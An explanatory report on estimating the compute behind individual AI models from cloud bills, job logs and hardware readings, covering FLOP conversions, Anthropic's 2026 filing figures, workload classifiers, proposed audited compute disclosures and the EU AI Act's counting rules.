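# Attributing cloud compute to deployed AI models from usage data

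## From a cloud bill to one model's compute: the quantities involved

In the AI industry, "compute" means computing power as a resource: the specialised chips, data centres and electricity needed to train AI models and run them for users. Many developers rent machines by the hour from cloud providers. Compute attribution uses the rental records, mainly invoices and usage logs, to estimate how much computation one model used.

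Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a sale of shares in October 2026 (Anthropic's *Form S-1*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. An outsider cannot work out the compute behind any single Claude model from these sums, because Anthropic runs its machines as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", uses four makes of chip, and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

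### Who wants the figure, and why no single record contains it

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that several laws attach duties to models whose training took more than a set number of operations, so a developer may need to know a model's compute. A regulator who receives that number will want a way to check it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and how it is split between training and serving, among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

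Auditors may soon have a use for it too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish a breakdown of their compute by activity, perhaps every two weeks, and that a third party verify it, so that the world could tell whether an agreed slowdown of AI research was happening. Anthropic has offered compute allocation as a public measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A cloud customer reporting its emissions also needs to know how much machine time its models took. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) includes environmental data in what providers' records could supply.

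The quantity needed depends on the purpose. A legal test requires the number of operations used to train one model, while an emissions report requires machine time and electricity use, including the electricity that idle chips draw.

The records are also split between parties. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, according to the *FAQ* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The cloud company knows the customer's name, the hardware and the hours, but Heim and colleagues explain that it typically cannot inspect the customer's code or data, by design. The developer's engineers know which model they were training but may never see the invoice.

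Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models themselves and sell access to them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* leaves open whether the capacity they use for this belongs in the developer's total, since the developer earns a smaller share of the revenue and may have no operational control over the machines.

### The chain from money to a named model

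Getting from a bill to a model takes three conversions, and each needs information that the previous record lacks.

| Conversion | What one must know | Where the information usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Money to accelerator-hours | The price per hour of each type of chip, with discounts and minimum charges | Contracts and invoices |
| Accelerator-hours to FLOP | The chip's peak throughput and the utilisation achieved | The maker's datasheet; the engineers' measurements |
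| FLOP to a named model | Which job ran on which chips, and which version of which model it trained or served | The developer's own logs |

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic. The best-known kinds are the GPU, which began as a graphics chip, and Google's TPU. One accelerator reserved or used for one hour is an accelerator-hour, or a GPU-hour if the chip is a GPU. If a customer paid the same price for every hour, dividing the bill by that price would give the number of accelerator-hours. But Anthropic owes some suppliers a minimum whether or not it uses the machines, and Tom's Hardware reports that the short-term capacity it buys when demand is high typically costs more per unit. A dollar may therefore buy fewer hours in one month than in another, and some of the spending pays for capacity that does no work.

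A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. People regularly confuse FLOP, a count of operations, with FLOP per second, a measure of speed, because the abbreviations look alike. Chips often multiply and add in one step, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills in its database of models, counts as two FLOP to match how chipmakers state performance.

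Peak throughput is a chip's theoretical maximum FLOP per second in a given number format. It depends on the format because chips process shorter numbers faster. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that going from 16 bits per number to 8 typically doubles the rate. Using the datasheet figure for the wrong one of these two formats would therefore typically put a compute estimate off by a factor of two.

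Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak throughput that a job achieves in useful arithmetic, and in practice it is always below 100%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large training runs spread over many chips. The rest is lost to waiting, because data has to move through the chip's memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Monitoring software often uses "utilisation" to mean the share of time the chip was busy, which can be 100% even when the chip does only a third of the arithmetic it is capable of.

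Put together, the first two conversions make one equation:

FLOP = (money ÷ price per accelerator-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak throughput × utilisation

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same equation in reverse to estimate the dollar cost of training runs from their FLOP. The following hypothetical example uses their inputs. A company spends $3 million on Nvidia H800 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, which buys 1.5 million GPU-hours. The H800's peak throughput with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at full speed the chips would perform about 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴. If 60% of the GPU-hours in the job logs went to training one model, and utilisation was the same throughout, that model's share is a little under 10²⁴ FLOP.

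This estimate is less precise than it looks, because Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 and, for most kinds of training, utilisation between 15% and 35%. Within those ranges, the same $3 million could have paid for about 0.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a difference of nearly a factor of five. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about which model the compute was used for.

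### Parameters, tokens and how a model answers a request

The equation above starts from the machines. To say anything about what the machines were doing, one also needs the vocabulary of the models.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of them, and running such a model consists mostly of multiplying its input by its parameters. The input and output come in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains, so billing systems count tokens carefully, regardless of how well machine time is recorded.

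Some models do not use all of their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. The parameters a token uses are called active parameters, and processing the token takes roughly two FLOP for each of them, by the rule of thumb in Erben and colleagues. The machines must still hold all the parameters in memory, but estimating FLOP from the total parameter count overstates the arithmetic, in some models many times over.

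A model handles a user's request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The two phases need a similar amount of arithmetic per token, but decode takes more machine time per token. During prefill the chip can do many calculations in parallel, whereas at each step of decode it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce one more token, and it spends much of its time waiting for them.

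Operators reduce this problem by batching, which means running many users' requests through the model together on the same chips, so that one fetch from memory is enough for all of them. Batching makes serving far cheaper, but many requests then usually share each accelerator-hour spent on serving, and no meter on the chip can measure how much of the hour each one took. Dividing the hour therefore requires choosing a rule, such as the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a shared cost.

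### Training, serving and the family behind one name

Training compute is the FLOP used to produce a model's parameters, under a stated rule about what counts. Serving compute, also called inference compute, is the FLOP or accelerator-hours used to run the finished model for users. Training compute stops growing when the developer stops training the model, but serving compute grows with every request, so a figure for serving compute means little without a time period.

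Counting all of a company's compute spending outside of serving as training gives a badly wrong figure for any single model. Denain and Wu compared the research and development compute of three companies with the estimated cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The error bars are wide and there are only three companies, but they differ greatly in size, with OpenAI spending $5 billion in the year studied and MiniMax $141 million. The rest of the spending went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Whether any of it counts toward a released model's training compute depends on the attribution rule used.

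Some training also uses chips in the same way as serving. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, the model writes answers, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters based on the grades. Writing the answers is the same operation as serving a customer and has the same low utilisation. Denain and Wu therefore use a lower range of utilisation for this stage.

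It can also be unclear what counts as "one model". A developer usually trains a large base model and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. One base model can give rise to a chat assistant, a coding assistant and several updated versions. Customers may see a single product name for all of them, or the same name for different parameters in different months. Erben and colleagues observe that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

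How much this matters depends on how much of the compute the variants share, which can be nearly all of it. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues guess that one stage of fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as the initial training. For R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length, they estimate that the later training took about 20% of the compute budget. The training compute of a lightly tuned variant therefore depends almost entirely on whether the base model's training is counted.

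Both conventions are in use. Epoch AI includes the base model in the training compute it records for a model, and keeps a separate column for fine-tuning. Denain and Wu, who were adding up a company's spending, counted each base model once, however many variants the company released. Each convention suits its purpose, but adding together per-model figures that each include the same base counts that base more than once, so the total can exceed all the computing the company did.

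### How much compute, and whose

Finding one model's compute thus requires answering two independent questions, how much compute the machines performed and which model it was for. Heim and colleagues call these tasks compute accounting and workload classification. They illustrate the difference with one set of accelerators over one stretch of time. A customer could use the machines for a single large training run, several small ones, or serving a finished model, and the total compute could be the same in each case.

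Measuring total compute more accurately does not make the split between models more accurate. Suppose a developer knows to the minute how many GPU-hours its cluster used last month, but an engineer logged a week of experiments for the next model under the current model's name. The total will match the cloud provider's invoice, so the check an accountant would naturally run will pass, even though the figures for both models are wrong. Hardware readings cannot correct the split where jobs share a chip because, as Erben and colleagues point out, GPU utilisation readings do not separate processes that run in parallel.

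To get the split right, someone has to label the work as it happens. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each job's GPU-hours, its chip type, and the person or account behind it. For jobs that run a finished model, companies would also log the model's name and the number of tokens. They give an example of a disclosure based on such a log, with invented figures, in which 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers.

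However, even a correct split does not give the FLOP used by each activity. Dean and Larsen's percentages are shares of GPU-hours, so converting them to FLOP would require the total GPU-hours and the utilisation of each activity. Shares of spending also need to be adjusted for utilisation. Denain and Wu caution that research tends to run at lower utilisation than final training runs, so a dollar of research probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training.

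Idle capacity, meaning accelerators that a company pays for or keeps switched on while they do no work, shows even more clearly why the choice of unit matters. It makes up 7% of Dean and Larsen's example. A count of FLOP leaves it out, because idle chips perform none. But it still adds to costs and emissions, so whoever reports those has to decide which models to assign it to, or whether to report it separately.

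Heim and colleagues treat a customer's total compute as an upper limit on any one workload, since no workload can have used more than the total. If the total is below the threshold of interest, there is no immediate need to divide it among workloads, unless the customer ran part of the same workload on another provider's machines.

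## What cloud bills and usage logs record

Training or serving an AI model generates records ranging from the company's contract with its cloud provider to logs of individual user requests. The contract may give a single sum for ten years of spending, while a line in the request log may cover a few seconds of work. Only the more detailed records name jobs or models, and companies rarely share them, so outsiders mostly work from contracts and spending totals.

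| Record | Who holds it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Contract commitment | Both parties, and investors if securities law requires disclosure | Money promised over several years |
| Invoice | The provider and the customer's finance staff | Money owed for a month of services |
| Billing export with tags | The provider and the customer's cloud administrators | Cost and quantity for each machine or service, by hour or day |
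| Job-scheduler log | Whoever runs the cluster, usually the developer | Accelerators reserved for each job, with start and end times |
| Hardware counters | Whoever operates the machines | Chip activity, memory traffic and power |
| Request log | The company serving the model | Tokens read and written, by request and model name |

### Commitments and invoices

A contract commitment is a promise to pay, so it is a poor measure of how much computing the customer does now. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045. Spreading the whole sum evenly to 2045 would give about $47 billion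 a year, well below the amount due in the first year. Tom's Hardware took the five deals with the largest stated amounts, spread most of them evenly over their own shorter terms, and got $103 billion a year, well above the first-year amount.

The total also depends on which contracts it includes. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that an earlier total of $895.4 billion left out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements with no fixed sum. Other contracts are large but easy to leave. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in the COLOSSUS data centres, according to a passage from SpaceX's share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer. Over three years that comes to about $45 billion, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The passage includes the price but not the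 number of chips.

Invoices come later and are closer to actual use, but each covers only one provider. The writer Ed Zitron published figures showing that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon Web Services in 2025 through September. As OSNews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* points out, these figures exclude Anthropic's spending on Google's services. An estimate of the company's compute based on them would therefore miss all the work that ran on Google's machines.

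Some developers have no outside invoice for most of their computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips and allocate only some of them to frontier AI research. Only the parent companies' internal records could show how much computing each lab used.

### Exports, job logs, counters and request logs

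A billing export is the itemised data behind an invoice. It typically has a line for each machine or service in each hour or day, with the type of machine, the quantity and the price. Customers can also tag the machines they rent with labels such as a project or team name, and the export includes these tags. An analyst with this file can add up the hours for each type of chip without guessing a price.

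Tags are limited because they label machines rather than the jobs that run on them. If a developer rents 10,000 GPUs as one cluster and runs hundreds of jobs on it, every billing line for the cluster has the same tag. A customer who rents access to a hosted model often gets a billing line that shows the number of tokens but no machine time.

A job scheduler, such as Slurm, queues jobs on a cluster and assigns machines to them. Its log records who submitted each job, how many accelerators the job received, and when it started and ended. A job that held 512 GPUs for ten hours appears as 5,120 GPU-hours, even if it froze after ten minutes.

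Schedulers also record usage by job, but people usually want to know about a whole training run, which can include many jobs. When hardware fails, engineers restart the run from the last saved copy of the model. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. Unless engineers label every restart consistently, someone has to work out afterwards which jobs belonged to the run and decide whether to count the work lost in each crash towards the model.

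Hardware counters would reveal a frozen job because they record how much of the time an accelerator's arithmetic units are working, how much data passes through its memory and how much power it draws. These readings come closest to measuring computation, but they don't include the model's name, and operators often keep the detailed ones only briefly because thousands of chips produce so many. The readings also include arithmetic that training software repeats to save memory, which some definitions of training compute leave out.

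The most detailed record is the request log, where the company serving the model stores each request's token count, time, customer account and model name. The log usually doesn't show which chips processed the request or how many other requests they were processing at the time. It also leaves out training, except for answers the model generates during training if the developer runs those requests through the same system that serves customers.

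### Why a bill is a poor measure of use

Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 GPUs for a 730-hour month at $2 per GPU-hour, for a bill of $1.46 million. The developer's jobs occupy the GPUs for only 438,000 of the 730,000 GPU-hours it paid for. Even if the bill and the price are both accurate, dividing the bill by the price gives 730,000 GPU-hours, which overstates use by two-thirds.

Long-term contracts with minimum payments, such as Anthropic's, make this kind of error likely. Tom's Hardware lists minimums for Google and Amazon, whereas Nscale, a data-centre company, bills only as it delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it. Even Nscale's bills would show how much capacity Anthropic had available, not how much it used.

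Prices also differ, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the chip. Anthropic, for example, pays more for short-term capacity, and spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Some suppliers are also investors, so the prices they charge may not be available to other customers. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, and TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) describes Anthropic's purchases of Amazon's cloud services and chips as made in return. Comparing leases with cloud services per hour would also make leased chips look cheaper than they are, because Anthropic's stated rent for TPU equipment from Broadcom, about $161.2 billion, excludes interest, while a cloud provider's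 hourly price normally has to cover its financing costs.

A billing unit may not measure what its name suggests. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, bills its customers' use of language models in "compute-seconds", but it calculates them by multiplying tokens by a fixed rate for each model, not by timing the chips. The rate is the same whether a request ran alone on an accelerator or shared it with a hundred others.

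Ordinary prices per token have the same problem. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". The customer's bill doesn't show how much of that 40% came from using less computation. Carbon estimates that multiply spending by a fixed factor have all of these errors too.

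### Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, is an unusually detailed public record of an AI developer's compute spending. The document is preliminary, and its cover states that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the Commission has not passed judgement on its accuracy. Rijo adds that the interim accounts in the November amendment are unaudited.

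Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). The accounts list the $2.38 billion for serving as cost of revenue, the category for what it costs to supply paying customers. This is not the same as Anthropic's spending on serving compute. Tom's Hardware gives 27% as the largest share of the compute bill that could have gone to serving customers, presumably because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute.

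Cost of revenue also leaves out some serving. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million, and including it would raise the upper limit on serving's share of the bill to about 34%. Use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff is counted as research and development, even though the chips do the same work for staff as for customers.

More fundamentally, the $2.38 billion already depends on an attribution rule that outsiders don't know, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost of its shared machines. The same work on the same machines would produce one figure if Anthropic charged each activity for the hours it reserved, and a different one if it spread the cost of idle machines across all activities or assigned all of that cost to research.

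Anthropic recognises compute costs "as compute becomes available to us", so the timing of its expenses depends on when capacity is delivered. It orders much of that capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand surged, its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic links the rise to those advance purchases.

Little of the capacity can have been idle for lack of customers, because Anthropic says demand consistently exceeded its compute. Some of the extra serving probably came from greater efficiency, and some may have come from machines previously used for other work, neither of which would change the total. The total can also rise without more serving when a large delivery arrives before there are customers to use it, and the company warns that this may reduce its margins.

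### From dollars to accelerator-hours

Converting the $8.945 billion into accelerator-hours requires an average price, which the public accounts of the filing do not include. Tom's Hardware also found no breakdown of the spending among Anthropic's four makes of chip. A hypothetical estimate could assume that the average price was between $2 and $4 per accelerator-hour, that all of the money was spent on accelerators, and that each accelerator performed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second (30% of a peak of 10¹⁵).

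| Hypothetical result for January to June 2026 | At $2 per hour | At $4 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 4.5 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Accelerators, if all ran for the full 181 days | 1.03 million | 515,000 |
| FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

The price is uncertain by a factor of two, so the hours are too. The FLOP estimates have the same uncertainty because every later step only multiplies the hours. Measuring utilisation perfectly would not reduce it. Both columns are also too high if some of the $8.945 billion was spent on storage, networks or ordinary servers, which "infrastructure" could well include.

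A newer chip usually costs more per hour and also performs more FLOP per hour, so if the analyst is unsure of the price only because the type of chip is unknown, the errors in price and in FLOP per hour partly cancel. Errors from unknown discounts or contract lengths do not cancel this way, because the same chip performs the same FLOP per hour at any price.

Using one price for every period can also distort growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That is about 2.2 times the first-half quarterly average. But the $5.0 billion of short-term compute probably accounts for about half of the third-quarter spending. If, hypothetically, short-term capacity cost $4 per hour and everything else cost $2, that spending would have bought about 3.75 billion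 accelerator-hours, compared with 5 billion at a uniform $2. If Anthropic bought no short-term capacity earlier in the year, its compute would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 over the first-half quarterly average.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year over the longer run. Accelerator-hours could have grown faster or slower than spending, depending on how prices changed.

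### What a cloud provider could work out

A cloud provider is much better placed to attribute compute than a reader of the accounts, because it knows its own prices and which chips it supplied. Heim and colleagues made an early, detailed case for using this knowledge in regulation. They warn that governments largely depend on what AI developers report about themselves, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. They want cloud providers to keep records and verify identities for the largest AI customers, much as banks already do to help governments stop money laundering. Compute accounting is part of the role they propose.

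At a minimum, a cloud provider has billing information and basic technical data about how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to develop ways of recognising a large training run and quantifying its compute. Finding out what kind of data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would currently require access to the customer's code and data. The researchers hope that "confidential computing", in which customers could prove facts about a job without exposing its contents, will eventually make this access unnecessary.

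The claim about compute is plausible for an upper limit, which is the rented hours multiplied by the chips' peak throughput. Billing data alone can't bring the estimate much below that limit, because a reserved chip costs the same whether it is training a model or idle. The provider needs the technical data, such as power readings, to narrow the estimate further. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers might disguise their workloads, and list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems.

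A more practical obstacle is that large developers use several providers. Tom's Hardware names Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda among Anthropic's suppliers, so no single provider's records would cover all of Anthropic's compute. A regulator would have to collect records from each provider and add them up. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to companies that supply compute to their own AI teams, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its use internal.

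Governments have put little of this into practice. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The Department of Commerce proposed rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department finalized the rules. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training, but it does not require cloud providers to report the compute they supplied.

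Billing data has improved, mainly because customers wanted to control their costs. In 2024 the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing cloud spending, published the first full version of FOCUS, a common format for billing exports that makes it easier to combine records from several providers. Later versions can mark reserved capacity as used or unused, which removes part of the idle-capacity error. However, a machine can count as used once the customer has switched it on, even if no job is running. FOCUS also relies on the customer's own tags to identify projects and models, so if a developer never tagged its work, the export still doesn't show which project or model used the compute.

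## Sorting logged work and assigning it to a model

A log entry records which chips ran and for how long. To count that time towards a model's training compute, someone has to decide what kind of work the chips did and which model it was for. Identifying the kind of work usually depends on evidence, but assigning it to a model depends more on rules, because one job can contribute to several models and laws differ on which contributions count.

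### Telling training from serving

Job metadata is the easiest evidence to use. A request made with a customer's access key counts as customer use, and one made with an employee's key counts as internal use. A job that ran a training script on a large dataset was some kind of training. Metadata is less helpful for separating a model's final training run from a research experiment, since both can run the same script on the same data. The final run is the one whose parameters the developer released, and the developer may not make that decision until weeks after the job ended.

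Cloud providers usually can't see scripts or datasets. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could define the technical characteristics of large training runs, or train a classifier to recognise such runs from readings across the cluster, and compare the results with customers' declarations. They cite a 2022 study in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, but warn that this may not hold for frontier models in commercial data centres. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, also from 2024, listed as an open question whether providers' data could reliably show that a training job had crossed a compute threshold.

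Later research has answered part of that question, because training uses power in a recognisable pattern. In a large run, the chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) puts the length of this cycle at about a second. It models a data centre's power use and concludes that a meter outside the operator's control could detect the cycle.

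*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 GPU ten million times a second. Its 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training was particularly recognisable because it includes the optimizer update, a step that adjusts the model's parameters and does not occur in serving.

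Readings from the chip also work and need no extra equipment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records of such readings, covering over 100 hours. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that a method of this kind, taking one reading a second, was 98.2% accurate, falling to between 43% and 87% on the hardest jobs when operators disguised them. More detailed readings can be impractical for routine logging. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a method using them that identified serving jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy, but with an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%.

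A classifier that is 97% accurate can still distort the total for training. Suppose a cluster runs for 1 million GPU-hours, of which 100,000 are training, and the classifier mislabels 3% of the training hours and 3% of the rest. It misses 3,000 hours of training and wrongly adds 27,000 hours of other work, so its total is 124,000 hours, or 24% too high. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total but still can't tell which hours were mislabeled, so the figure for any particular model stays uncertain.

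These classifiers also can't determine what the work was for. A developer may run a model to serve customers, help staff, write answers for reinforcement learning or generate synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for use in training). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two become more alike. For jobs like these, the purpose has to come from the developer's own records.

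### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published two proposals for keeping such records and letting outsiders check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) made the general case for these audited disclosures as a first step towards deliberately slowing AI development. A week later Dean and Larsen set out the procedure.

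The company starts with a database of all the GPU-hours it uses. Besides basic fields, such as the chip type and the account behind the job, an entry for research and development lists the code, the datasets, and pointers to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. An entry for serving a customer also records whether the work feeds into training, and includes the transcript unless the customer has an agreement under which the company keeps no data. In the proposal's example, one research entry records 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips spent running a script called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9.

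Next the company adds up the hours, first converting them to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 GPU, because newer chips do more work per hour. The conversion rate affects each activity's share of the total whenever different activities run on different chips. Suppose a company uses 1 million H100-hours for research and 1 million hours on a newer chip for serving customers. Research is a third of the total if the newer chip counts as two H100s, and a quarter if it counts as three. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the rates they use.

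The company then classifies the work, partly with AI models and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen's most important distinction is between "capabilities" work and everything else. They define capabilities work as anything that makes AI models at all more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running models to help with any of these. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

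Some work belongs in two categories, because a company can train on the answers it gives to customers. In the proposal's invented example, 2 of the 19 percentage points for serving customers are for work that also feeds back into training. Dean and Larsen apparently add these 2 points to the 64% for capabilities research to get the 66% in their summary.

The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including downtime, new racks not yet in use, and spare machines kept ready for failures. If it calculates this by subtracting logged hours from the hours its chips were available, any job missing from the log will count as idle time. An auditor therefore has reason to examine the idle figure closely, even when it is small.

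The published disclosure would contain the allocation, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, so readers could judge the classification. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish this where misreporting has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California law, and moving to financial reports or direct regulation as soon as possible.

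Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see went where the company claims, and that there isn't any other compute. The log helps with the first, but it would have no entry for a job on an undisclosed cluster. For the second, the auditor would need separate evidence, such as chip purchases or cloud invoices.

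Dean and Larsen think this basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, though this figure is an estimate, not a trial result.

Classification is probably the hardest step. Earlier in 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicted that a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows more about the work and most research is probably a mixture of the two. The paper proposed making companies publish the code and results of whatever they counted as safety research. A company that counted capabilities work as safety research would then pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. The paper acknowledged that companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety research to avoid leaking them.

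Dean and Larsen count all mixed research as capabilities work, which makes the rule harder to exploit. But under a cap on capabilities compute, each GPU-hour spent on a safety project with a minor useful side effect would use up as much of the allowance as a GPU-hour spent building a stronger model. Companies might then do less of the safety research that the proposal is meant to leave room for.

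The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to slow development another way, by blocking companies from using their new models internally. Lifland and Dean replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (published under their forum names, elifland and romeo, 2026). They judged a cap on research compute to be about as good or slightly better, and a combination of both to be best if politics were no obstacle. This disagreement is more about what to do with the figures than how to produce them. Lifland had already argued that limits on internal use require much the same records, since an auditor would still have to separate staff use from customer use and make sure that no restricted model was running on hidden machines.

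All of these disclosures would sort compute by activity rather than by model. In the proposed database, entries for serving have a field for the model's name, but entries for research and development don't. Someone would have to work out from the script and dataset which released model, if any, the 96,000-hour job helped to train.

### What counts towards one model

One way to assign work to a model is to start from the released model and trace its history backwards. A particular job produced the file that contains its parameters. That job started from a file produced by an earlier job, and so on back to the beginning of pre-training, the long initial run on a very large dataset. Each job also read datasets, which other jobs may have generated. Pointers between jobs, like those in Dean and Larsen's log, make this history easier to trace. The developer also needs a rule for where to stop,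 because an older model may have written part of the data, and that model had training data and predecessors of its own.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give detailed rules of this kind for applying the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developers of models with systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

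They also define a model broadly. A model begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards, even after release, counts as further development of the same model. A developer therefore can't restart the count by giving each update a new name. Different rules apply if another company modifies the model.

Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other compute that directly updates a model's parameters count toward that model's total. Compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, including for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer merges the parameters of several models, or starts from existing parameters, the compute that trained those parameters also counts.

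The European Commission says developers need not count the compute used for evaluations or for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They may also leave out research that helped only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data. In distillation, where one model, usually smaller, learns to imitate a parent model, they need not count the parent's training. They may also exclude the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning, and arithmetic that the software repeats to save memory.

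The exemption for research probably excludes the most compute, because only a small share of the research and development compute in Denain and Wu's study went to final training runs. The exemption for evaluations and red-teaming fits one aim of *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, to avoid discouraging work that reduces risk. Erben and colleagues advise against also exempting safety-oriented training, because it is often hard to distinguish from training that improves capabilities and can improve them too.

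Some of these distinctions depend on what happens after a job has finished. If a developer generates a batch of synthetic data, the whole batch counts if the developer trains on a tenth of it, but none of it counts if the experiment fails and the developer discards everything. The log entries could be identical in both cases when the jobs run, so the developer has to be able to reclassify old entries once it learns whether the output was used.

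The European Commission also uses a narrower count for a lower threshold. A model that generates text, speech, images or video is normally classed as "general-purpose", with lighter duties, if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP. If it is not a systemic-risk model, that total includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the guidelines, depending on which threshold the developer is checking.

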